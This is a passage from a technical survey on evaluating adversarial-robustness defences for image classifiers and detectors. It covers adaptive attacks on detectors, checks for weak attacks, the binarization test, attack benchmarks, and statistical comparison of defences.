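Sometimes a better objective makes a two-part loss unnecessary. Roth and colleagues published a detector in 2019 under the title "The Odds are Odd", based on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than clean images. If z_i is the classifier's raw score for class i and y is the class it predicts, its lead over class i is ℓ_i(x) = z_y(x) − z_i(x). The detector adds random noise δ many times and measures how much of the lead disappears:

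$$T_i(x)=\ell_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

The defence rejects an image if T_i exceeds a threshold for any class i. The thresholds are set for a fixed false-positive rate. The claimed detection rate for attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why the usual attacks triggered the alarm. PGD makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong class, so the lead starts out abnormally large and has a lot to lose. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change have the opposite problem. Their images lie just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. The developers had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more resistant to noise but still leaves the lead abnormally large. These invented numbers show the pattern, with a threshold of 4:

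| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 | No |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Smallest change | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 | Yes |
| PGD with EOT | 60 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Scores copied from a clean image | 10 | 7 | 3 | No |

The last row is the attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried first. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and changed x′ until the classifier gave it nearly the same scores, by minimising

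$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If the scores match, the classifier gives the wrong label with ordinary confidence. This logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise, but only 10% when it used ten. The extra tests weakened the detector because each test can raise false alarms, so the developers had to loosen the thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate fixed.

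The researchers then applied EOT to the matching objective so that the scores also stayed ordinary under noise. The detection rate dropped to 0%, below the detector's false-positive rate on clean images. EOT had achieved little in the developers' own test because they had combined it with an objective that produced suspicious images.

Hosseini and colleagues independently found a very similar attack in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to fail if the detector protects an adversarially trained classifier, because matching another image's scores is difficult on such classifiers. They leave open how well that combination would resist a better attack.

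### What a robust detector would imply

Detection looks easier than classification, because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. He calls a system with a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies x itself, and either refuses or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust on the same image at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, which may be altered, the new classifier works as follows:

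1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the original system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the system refuses x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

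$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\le \mathrm{dist}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{dist}(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

so the label of x′ is correct too. The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in the second step is far too slow for a real neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. It also doesn't prove any detector's results false, since slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes attacks that cover part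 of an image with a patch if the change is measured by the patch's size.

The theorem is most useful as a plausibility check. An evaluator adds up the detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100% to get a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy claimed at ε. The evaluator then compares this estimate with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. The table gives four of the comparisons for CIFAR-10, with classifiers from 2021.

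| Detector's researchers | Norm and ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For the detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the three error rates are 20%, 19% and 5%, and subtracting them from 100% leaves 56%. Most of the detectors' developers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst case. His comparison therefore gives good reason not to take those results as evidence of robustness, although the detectors may well have caught the attacks that the developers ran.

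A detector whose claims pass the plausibility check can still be evaded. "The Odds are Odd" was one of the two detectors that passed, but attacks using logit matching with EOT evaded it every time.

### Training detectors against these attacks

Developers can also train a detector on attacks designed to evade it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) did this in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* with a method called RADAR. They first trained detectors on ordinary PGD images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. These detectors recognised PGD images perfectly, but the orthogonal attack had an average SR@5 of 84% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets. After they retrained the detectors on images from the orthogonal attack, that attack's average success was at most 1% at ε = 16/255.

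That is a large improvement against this attack, but there are several reasons to doubt that the detectors are robust. The attack became less successful as the perturbation budget grew, which can't happen if an attack is working properly, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. Success rates reached 17% at other budgets, generally smaller ones, and those successful images would also count as successes at 16/255.

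After the retraining, the attacker's loss also levelled off within a few steps, at a value orders of magnitude higher than before. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern. They report only PGD and the selective and orthogonal attacks against the retrained detectors, and all three follow gradients. Square Attack or logit matching would be a more independent test.

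Tramèr's check gives another reason to doubt the claimed robustness. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers has 94.2% clean accuracy, and its detector has an SR@5 of 0%. Subtracting the 5% of false alarms leaves a claimed robust accuracy of about 89% at 16/255, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 79% at 4/255, half that distance. The paper's claim that clean accuracy is unchanged also holds only for the classifier, because at this threshold the full system rejects 5% of clean images.

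Developers have kept testing detectors with attacks that use a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses how to reuse a detector after replacing the classifier whose internal activations it reads. It tests the reused detector with four such attacks, all with equal weights. The average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The table shows the results for each attack. A lower AUROC means that the attack evaded the detector better.

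| Attack | Steps | AUROC of GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| PGD with a margin loss | 40 | 0.885 |
| A version of APGD | 100 | 0.912 |

The weakest optimiser evaded the detector best, and attacks with more steps evaded it less well. Perturbation waste could explain this, if the longer attacks kept making the classifier more confident in its error instead of evading the detector. Or more of the FGSM images may have failed to fool the classifier and so looked harmless. Across all attacks on GraphRectify, the classifier still labelled about 9% of the attack images correctly. Success rates under the joint criterion would settle the matter, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far report AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with no matched false-positive rate. Their results support the claim that reusing a detector can beat retraining one under these four attacks,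 but don't show how often a determined attacker would both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

A test on sensor data gives a better idea of what a detector-aware attack can do. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft engine will last. The attacker alters the readings of a healthy engine so that the system orders urgent maintenance. One detector in the paper flags readings that are statistically far from normal ones. It stopped a fixed attack completely, but an attack that kept the detector's score below the threshold succeeded on 50.4% of healthy readings.

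Their own monitor uses the physical rule that an engine's remaining life can't rise and can't fall by more than one flight cycle per cycle. The monitor accepts only predictions within a single interval around the engine's recent history, so the researchers could calculate the attacker's best move exactly instead of searching for it. An attacker who could shift a prediction by up to 65 cycles succeeded 4.6% of the time.

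This is stronger evidence than a failed gradient attack, but it covers only single attacks. A persistent attacker can shift the history a little at a time. On a version of the monitor that stores only five predictions, a single attack succeeded on about 3% of healthy readings and a persistent one on 87%.

### Causing false alarms on purpose

An attacker may also want the system to refuse legitimate inputs. Arunkumar and colleagues list this as a second goal in their threat model, because an attacker who can't change a maintenance decision may still be able to send it to a human planner. They price each review at $45, for half an hour of the planner's time. An attacker who forces 100 reviews a day would use up 50 hours of planners' time.

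The threat model has to specify whose inputs the attacker can change. People who alter their own images gain little from having them rejected. Causing a rejection makes sense as an attack for someone who can put a sticker on a road sign or interfere with another company's sensors.

To measure it, the evaluator starts with the clean inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and searches for allowed changes that raise the detector's score above the frozen threshold:

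$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x':\,\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x')>0\big]$$

Attacking this forced-refusal rate involves only one objective, so PGD on d is a reasonable first attack, with a score-query attack as a check. Any attack gives only a lower bound on F. Random noise of the same size is a useful baseline. If the noise triggers far more alarms than clean inputs do, honest users with poor cameras will have trouble even without an attacker.

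Evasion results alone can completely miss this weakness. A detector that refuses every altered image, even when the change is harmless, would stop every evasion attack but have a forced-refusal rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold generally makes evasion harder and forced refusal easier, so the evaluator should report both S and F at each false-positive rate.

If a system has a memory, the evaluator should also count the clean inputs it refuses after the attack ends. The engine monitor doesn't add refused predictions to its history, so it may judge later readings against outdated predictions and refuse those readings too. This happened without an attacker when the monitor had a memory of five predictions. Its thresholds were meant to flag 5% of clean readings, but it flagged 14% until the researchers recalibrated it on whole engine histories. An attacker might be able to start such a run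 of refusals by altering a few readings.

Some attackers succeed if the system either misclassifies an input or rejects it. The system is robust to them on an image only if it accepts and correctly classifies every allowed alteration of it. The classifier alone would also classify all of these alterations correctly, so adding a detector can't improve robustness against these attackers and may reduce it.

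## Checking that the attack is strong enough

When an attack fails, the evaluator has to find out whether the defence stopped it or the attack was faulty. Some results never or rarely happen when an attack works properly, so they are warning signs of a fault. The table lists the most useful ones, most of which come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
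|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above chance at a very large ε | The search gets stuck, or the attack code has an error | Submit a uniformly grey image; look for zero gradients |
| Accuracy rises as ε grows | The step settings don't suit the larger budget | Change the step size; start from images that succeeded at the smaller ε |
| FGSM beats PGD | PGD's steps are too short or too long, or it keeps its last point instead of its best | Plot the loss at each step; try other step sizes |
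| A score-query attack beats gradient attacks | Gradient masking | Study the images that only the query attack breaks; try BPDA, EOT or another loss |
| Random search succeeds where PGD fails | Misleading gradients, or a defence that answers at random | Submit the unaltered image equally often |
| Accuracy still falls with more steps | The search hasn't finished | Keep doubling the steps until accuracy stops changing |

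### Very large perturbation budgets

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5. The attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.5, lower a white one to 0.5 and move every value in between to the same level, so every image can become the same uniform grey. A classifier without random components gives the grey picture a single label, which is right for only one class. If the test set has ten equally common classes, then

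$$\mathrm{RA}(f)\le \tfrac{1}{10}$$

An attack that leaves 40% accuracy at this budget has therefore missed an adversarial example for at least 30% of the images. The evaluator can confirm this with one query by submitting the grey picture. If the classes differ in size, the highest possible accuracy at this budget is the share of images in the most common class.

This limit doesn't apply to systems that can reject inputs, because a detector may rightly reject a plain grey picture. For those systems, the evaluator can set ε = 1, which lets the attacker replace an image with any other. Any clean image from another class that the system accepts and labels correctly is then a successful attack, so the success rate should be 100%.

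A robustness claim can also be impossible at a smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues note that changes of 0.2 per pixel make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can require larger changes than that for a typical digit. They recommend plotting accuracy against ε until it reaches zero.

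An attack that works well at ε = 0.5 may still be useless at 8/255, where successful perturbations are much rarer. This check can therefore expose a broken attack, but passing it is only weak evidence that an attack is strong enough.

The generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke by attacking one term of its score shows how the check can start an investigation. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built this classifier to model what the images of each class look like. It then uses Bayes' rule to pick the class that best explains the input:

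$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c}p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}$$

They expected adversarial examples to lie far from the normal images of the wrong class, and so to fit that class poorly. They tested the classifier with attacks from CleverHans, a public attack library.

Tramèr and colleagues saw it as a warning sign that the attacks in the published results had not reduced accuracy to 0%, even at ε = 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. This alone doesn't prove an error, because the grey-image argument allows about 10% accuracy on MNIST and doesn't apply at 25/255. But an attacker who can turn any digit into near-featureless grey would normally reduce accuracy to close to zero, so the result was a good reason to look further.

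More PGD steps and more random draws didn't help. The researchers then tried random changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, and accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image. This was another sign of a problem, because random search should do much worse than PGD. It led them to discover that the defence's random draws sometimes changed the label.

### Comparing attacks on the same images

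In the network-traffic study, PGD did worse than FGSM because its steps were too small. Against k-winners-take-all, a score-query attack worked better than gradient attacks because the defence masked its gradients.

Average success rates can hide problems like these. For example, PGD might break 600 of 1,000 images while Square Attack breaks 500, including 100 that PGD failed on. PGD's higher success rate looks normal, but PGD missed adversarial examples for at least those 100 images. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image. They expect very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds, and suggest checking whether those images have something in common.

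One recommendation for random search is to use about a hundred images and a few hundred thousand samples for each. The search starts with large changes to the original image, and after every success it samples only smaller ones. If it finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

If the defence makes random choices, the evaluator can fix them to one value and attack the model as an ordinary classifier. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and see when the success rate starts to drop. The evaluator can also remove the defence and attack the undefended model. If that model also appears robust, some other part of it is probably disrupting the attack.

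The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one needed a million. Attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. Doubling the steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often is therefore a better test than using any fixed number.

### Automatic indicators

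*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns symptoms like these into six automated tests, each with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a loss based on the raw scores |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT, or averaging over nearby points |
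| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but ends on a point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model used by the attack but not the real system | A stand-in and a loss that cover the whole defence |
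| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | A different loss |

Before the main attack, the evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of predictions on about ten images, since an attack with useless gradients wastes computing time. The next three indicators need the attack's results. If none of them shows a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it without a limit on ε.

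Silent success is a programming error in which an attack returns the last point of its search even when an earlier one fooled the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found it in the versions of PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, which were then the four most used Python attack libraries.

The researchers applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST. At 0.5, the grey-image argument alone would be enough to show that a high accuracy was spurious for any classifier without a detector. The table gives accuracy under an attack like the original one and under the repaired attack.

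| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | Indicators that fired on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
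| ADP ensemble | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (one detector) | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

No indicator fired for PGD on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. That is encouraging, but two networks are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms. The researchers also chose defences whose evaluations they already knew or suspected were wrong, so the results don't show how well the indicators would detect a new kind of failure.

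The indicators are still needed with APGD, which sets its own step size, because its results can depend heavily on the loss. With cross-entropy, it left defensive distillation at 99% accuracy, while with DLR it cut accuracy to 0%. On the "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" detector, cross-entropy got down to 3% and DLR only to 68%. DLR also did worse on deep neural rejection, which gives nearly equal scores to unfamiliar inputs. DLR divides by a gap between scores, and when that gap is tiny the loss works poorly.

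Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more published networks, and on each one the unconstrained attack failed for some of the ten images tested. They call these evaluations unreliable. The evidence of this is strongest for a network by Stutz and colleagues, which kept 90% accuracy at 8/255 and on which the unconstrained attack failed for all ten images. This is probably the confidence-calibrated network for which Stutz and colleagues' own attacks had already produced a robust error of 68.4% on CIFAR-10.

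The unconstrained attack failed on two to five images for each of the other five networks, which kept 47% to 65% accuracy at 8/255. These failures show that APGD can get stuck, which is a reason to try another loss. They don't show how much lower the true robust accuracy is, because an unconstrained search may get stuck far outside the 8/255 limit.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for signs of trouble in an attack on the real defence, where nobody knows which adversarial examples exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a modified defence that certainly has one. Their binarization test works as follows for a single clean image:

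1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of features.
2. Draw 999 random points inside the allowed region, leaving a small gap before its edge. Together with the clean image, they form class 0.
3. Draw one random point at a corner of the region, where every pixel changes by the full ε. This point forms class 1.
4. Train a new last layer to separate the two classes by their features. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
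5. Move the decision boundary close to the corner point, so that few other points fall in class 1, and scale the new scores to the range of the original ones.
6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image. It succeeds if it finds any allowed point in class 1.

The clean image is in class 0 and the corner point, at distance ε, is in class 1, so the corner point is an adversarial example. An attack that finds no adversarial example has missed it. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The researchers used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95. According to the conference version of the paper, they had to skip only a few images, all for mixup inference.

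They also run a random search on each new classifier. If it succeeds almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. On one defence, the original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, APGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. When they moved the decision boundary closer to the planted point, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes. But a developer could make the test so easy that almost any attack passes, so the attack's score means little unless the developer also reports the success rate of random search.

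For a defence with a detector, the planted point must be one that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test if the detector rarely flags anything near the image. A good attack should therefore also pass the researchers' inverted test, in which the planted point is one that the detector flags and the attack has to find a flagged input.

### Results of the binarization test

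Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on 13 published defences, three of which used detectors. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of these two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack originally used to evaluate it scored only 0.04. The researchers found that some layers kept updating their internal averages during the attack, which changed the network being attacked. They froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped to at most 1%.

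The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Their original attack ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that made the image's features resemble those of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. The paper calls them false positives, but for a reader who uses the test to find flaws they are misses. In the first, the defence takes a majority vote among three networks. The attack pushed images away from the label that the system predicted, even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the system's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because its new classifier always labels the clean image correctly. In the second, the test was too easy, as random search succeeded on more than 75% of images. The researchers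 had already used 9,999 inner points for this defence and suspect that the test needed many more.

Four of the stronger attacks, including the one by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot defence, also failed the test, although they broke the defences they targeted. A low score means that an attack's failures are poor evidence of robustness, but it doesn't cast doubt on the attack images that succeed.

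The study doesn't measure how often a sound evaluation would fail the test, because all 13 defences were less robust than their developers had reported. Running the test on well-studied adversarially trained networks would help to estimate how often this happens.

An attack that passes the test, even a hard version of it, may still be too weak. The new classifier has only two classes and a different last layer, and its planted example may be easier to find than the adversarial examples in the real system.

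### Different code for the same attack

An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original researchers' code. It tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and up to four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

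For each image, the benchmark records the smallest successful change that an attack found. From these distances it draws a curve of accuracy against ε. It also draws a curve for an ideal attack, which takes the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. If ρ is the network's clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack reaches 0% accuracy, and A and A\* the areas under the two curves up to ε₀, the attack's optimality is

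$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

For example, let ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, so ρε₀ = 0.09. If the area is 0.04 for the attack and 0.03 for the ideal one, the optimality is (0.09 − 0.04)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 83%. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ gets 0%, and one that matches the ideal attack on every image gets 100%. The benchmark averages this figure over the networks.

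Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. With changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, the original APGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could look for smaller changes. The gap might be much smaller without a limit on computation.

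Another difference came from the choice of loss. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues found that the original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used DLR. An evaluator whose attack fails should therefore try a second implementation and, if the results differ, find out why.

Some attacks failed even the check with a very large budget. Foolbox's ℓ∞ version of BB, an attack that follows the decision boundary, succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images, even though the benchmark counted successes at any distance.

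An attack's optimality is measured relative to the other attacks tested, so if all of them miss the same adversarial examples, the best can still score close to 100%. A high rank is a good reason to start with an attack, but it doesn't show that the attack suits a new defence.

### What checks and certificates can settle

No list of checks can prove that an attack is strong enough, because a defence may make the attack fail in a way that nobody has thought to test for. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences fail at least one. A developer could also adjust an attack until it passes every check without making it any better at breaking the defence.

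A failed check can refute an evaluation even if nobody has broken the defence. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. For example, a score of 0.04 on the binarization test was enough to disregard a reported accuracy of 60.15% before anyone had a working attack. After a failed check, the developers have to produce better evidence.

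Some checks give stronger evidence than others. If accuracy is still 40% when the budget is large enough to turn any image plain grey, or if the attack fails on an image at ε = 0.03 after succeeding at 0.02, it must have missed an adversarial example. An unstable loss or a low binarization score only shows that the attack has a weakness, and the accuracy it measured might still be close to the true value. For detectors, comparing the claimed robustness with that of the best known classifier at half the distance tests the claim itself, whichever attack the developers used.

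Where certificates exist, they give a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the permitted perturbations. If the best attack leaves 62% accuracy and certificates cover 60% of the images, a stronger attack could lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, so further checks on the attack are hardly worthwhile. If certificates cover only 5%, a stronger attack could lower accuracy much further, so the checks matter a great deal.

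A certificate can also be used to test the code. If an attack succeeds on an image while staying within its certified distance, there must be an error in the proof, its implementation or the attack's measurement of how much it changed the image.

For most defences, a proof of robustness isn't available. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that proof methods often worked only on networks designed for them, and that verifying even modestly sized ordinary networks was often too slow. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues found certified defences less robust than adversarial training. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a lower robustness figure with a proof and a higher one that depends on the strength of the attacks.

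## Combining the attacks and reporting the comparison

Once the attacks have run, the evaluator has several results for each defence, and the attacks will have broken different inputs. An attacker needs only one success per input, so an input counts as correct only if the system handles it correctly under every attack. If 𝒜 is the set of attacks and a(x) is the altered input that attack a makes from x, the figure to report is

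$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Suppose a system handles all of 1,000 clean inputs correctly. PGD breaks 400 of them, and a score-query attack breaks 350, including 230 that PGD also breaks. Together the attacks break 400 + 350 − 230 = 520 inputs, so robust accuracy is 48%. PGD alone would give 60% and the score-query attack alone 65%. The average of the two, 62.5%, is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack at random for each input and never tries the other.

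Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes close to this per-input worst case. Croce and Hein's main results for 46 networks support this. Combining AutoAttack's four attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the best single attack did. But the best attack varies between networks, so a ranking based on any one attack can be badly wrong. The table compares the network by Mądry and colleagues with one by Wang and Zhang, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

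| | Mądry and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 92.80% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 59.09% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 33.61% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 31.19% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 64.22% |
| Average of the four | 46.72% | 47.03% |
| Worst case for each image | 44.04% | 29.35% |

Wang and Zhang's network is more robust than the comparison network under two attacks, less robust under the other two, and equally robust on average. When each image is scored by its worst result across the four attacks, Wang and Zhang's network is almost 15 points less robust.

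The combination should include only attacks that the threat model allows. If the threat model limits queries, combining two query attacks that use 5,000 queries each assumes an attacker who can make 10,000. For a randomised defence, the final count again needs fresh random draws.

### Comparing two defences on the same inputs

Two defences usually fail on many of the same inputs, because some inputs are easy to attack whatever the defence. Comparing the defences input by input removes the variation caused by this shared difficulty, and can detect much smaller differences between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same method for comparing language models.

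In a hypothetical example, an evaluator attacks a new defence and an adversarially trained model on the same 1,000 test inputs. The evaluator counts any input that a system gets wrong or refuses before the attack as a failure for that system.

| | Robust model correct | Robust model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defence correct | 410 | 60 | 470 |
| New defence wrong | 30 | 500 | 530 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

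The new defence has 47% robust accuracy and the robust model 44%. McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which they differ. Let b = 60 be the number that only the new defence handles correctly, and c = 30 the number that only the robust model does. If the two were equally robust, each of these 90 inputs would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{30^2}{90}=10$$

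which gives a p-value of 0.0016. A difference this large would therefore be very unlikely if the defences were equally robust. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would run from −1.4 to 7.4 points and the difference would look like noise. With only 100 inputs and the same proportions, even the paired interval would run from about −3 to 9 points.

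When the defences differ on few inputs, the choice of formula matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact conditional version gave false positives 2% of the time on average, so it misses many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one of their medical examples, where 16 pairs favoured one side and 6 the other, the exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035. The simple interval above has a similar weakness, and Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, warns that it can include impossible values.

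Comparing ten defences pairwise takes 45 tests, and at the 5% level about two would show a difference by chance alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models pairwise and requires a p-value below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, for each pair. The correction can change the conclusions. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

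These tests account only for the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. The uncertainty from the strength of the attacks is often greater. Both robust accuracies are upper bounds, so the difference between them can be too high or too low. In the invented example, a better attack that broke another 31 inputs on the new defence would reverse the ranking, however small the p-value. The tests also compare only two particular trained networks, and a claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different random seeds.

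### Equal effort and identical attacks

Giving every attack the same number of steps or queries doesn't make the attacks equally strong. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to solve different problems for each of the graph defences they broke. One defence, ProGNN, learns a cleaned-up version of the graph during training. Ordinary PGD found changes to the training graph that worked only if the defence was trained with the same random seed as the attacked copy. Extra steps against that copy would not have addressed the cause. The researchers fixed the problem by training several copies with different seeds and choosing one at random for each PGD step.

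Their results also show how much defences can benefit when they all face the same attack. Graph neural networks classify the items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations, and the attacker adds or deletes links. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of links changed, and scored each defence by the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the links. A score of 0 means the defence does no better than that model, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table gives scores on Cora ML, a standard citation dataset, for attacks made after training.

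| Defence | Attack made for the undefended network | Attack made for this defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |

When every system faces the same altered graphs, all seven defences appear to beat the undefended network. When each defence faces an attack designed for it, three do worse than the undefended network, one does equally well, and only Soft-Median-GDC is clearly better. GNNGuard drops from second place to second last. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost half of the defences also did worse than the undefended network in their other tests of attacks on the whole graph.

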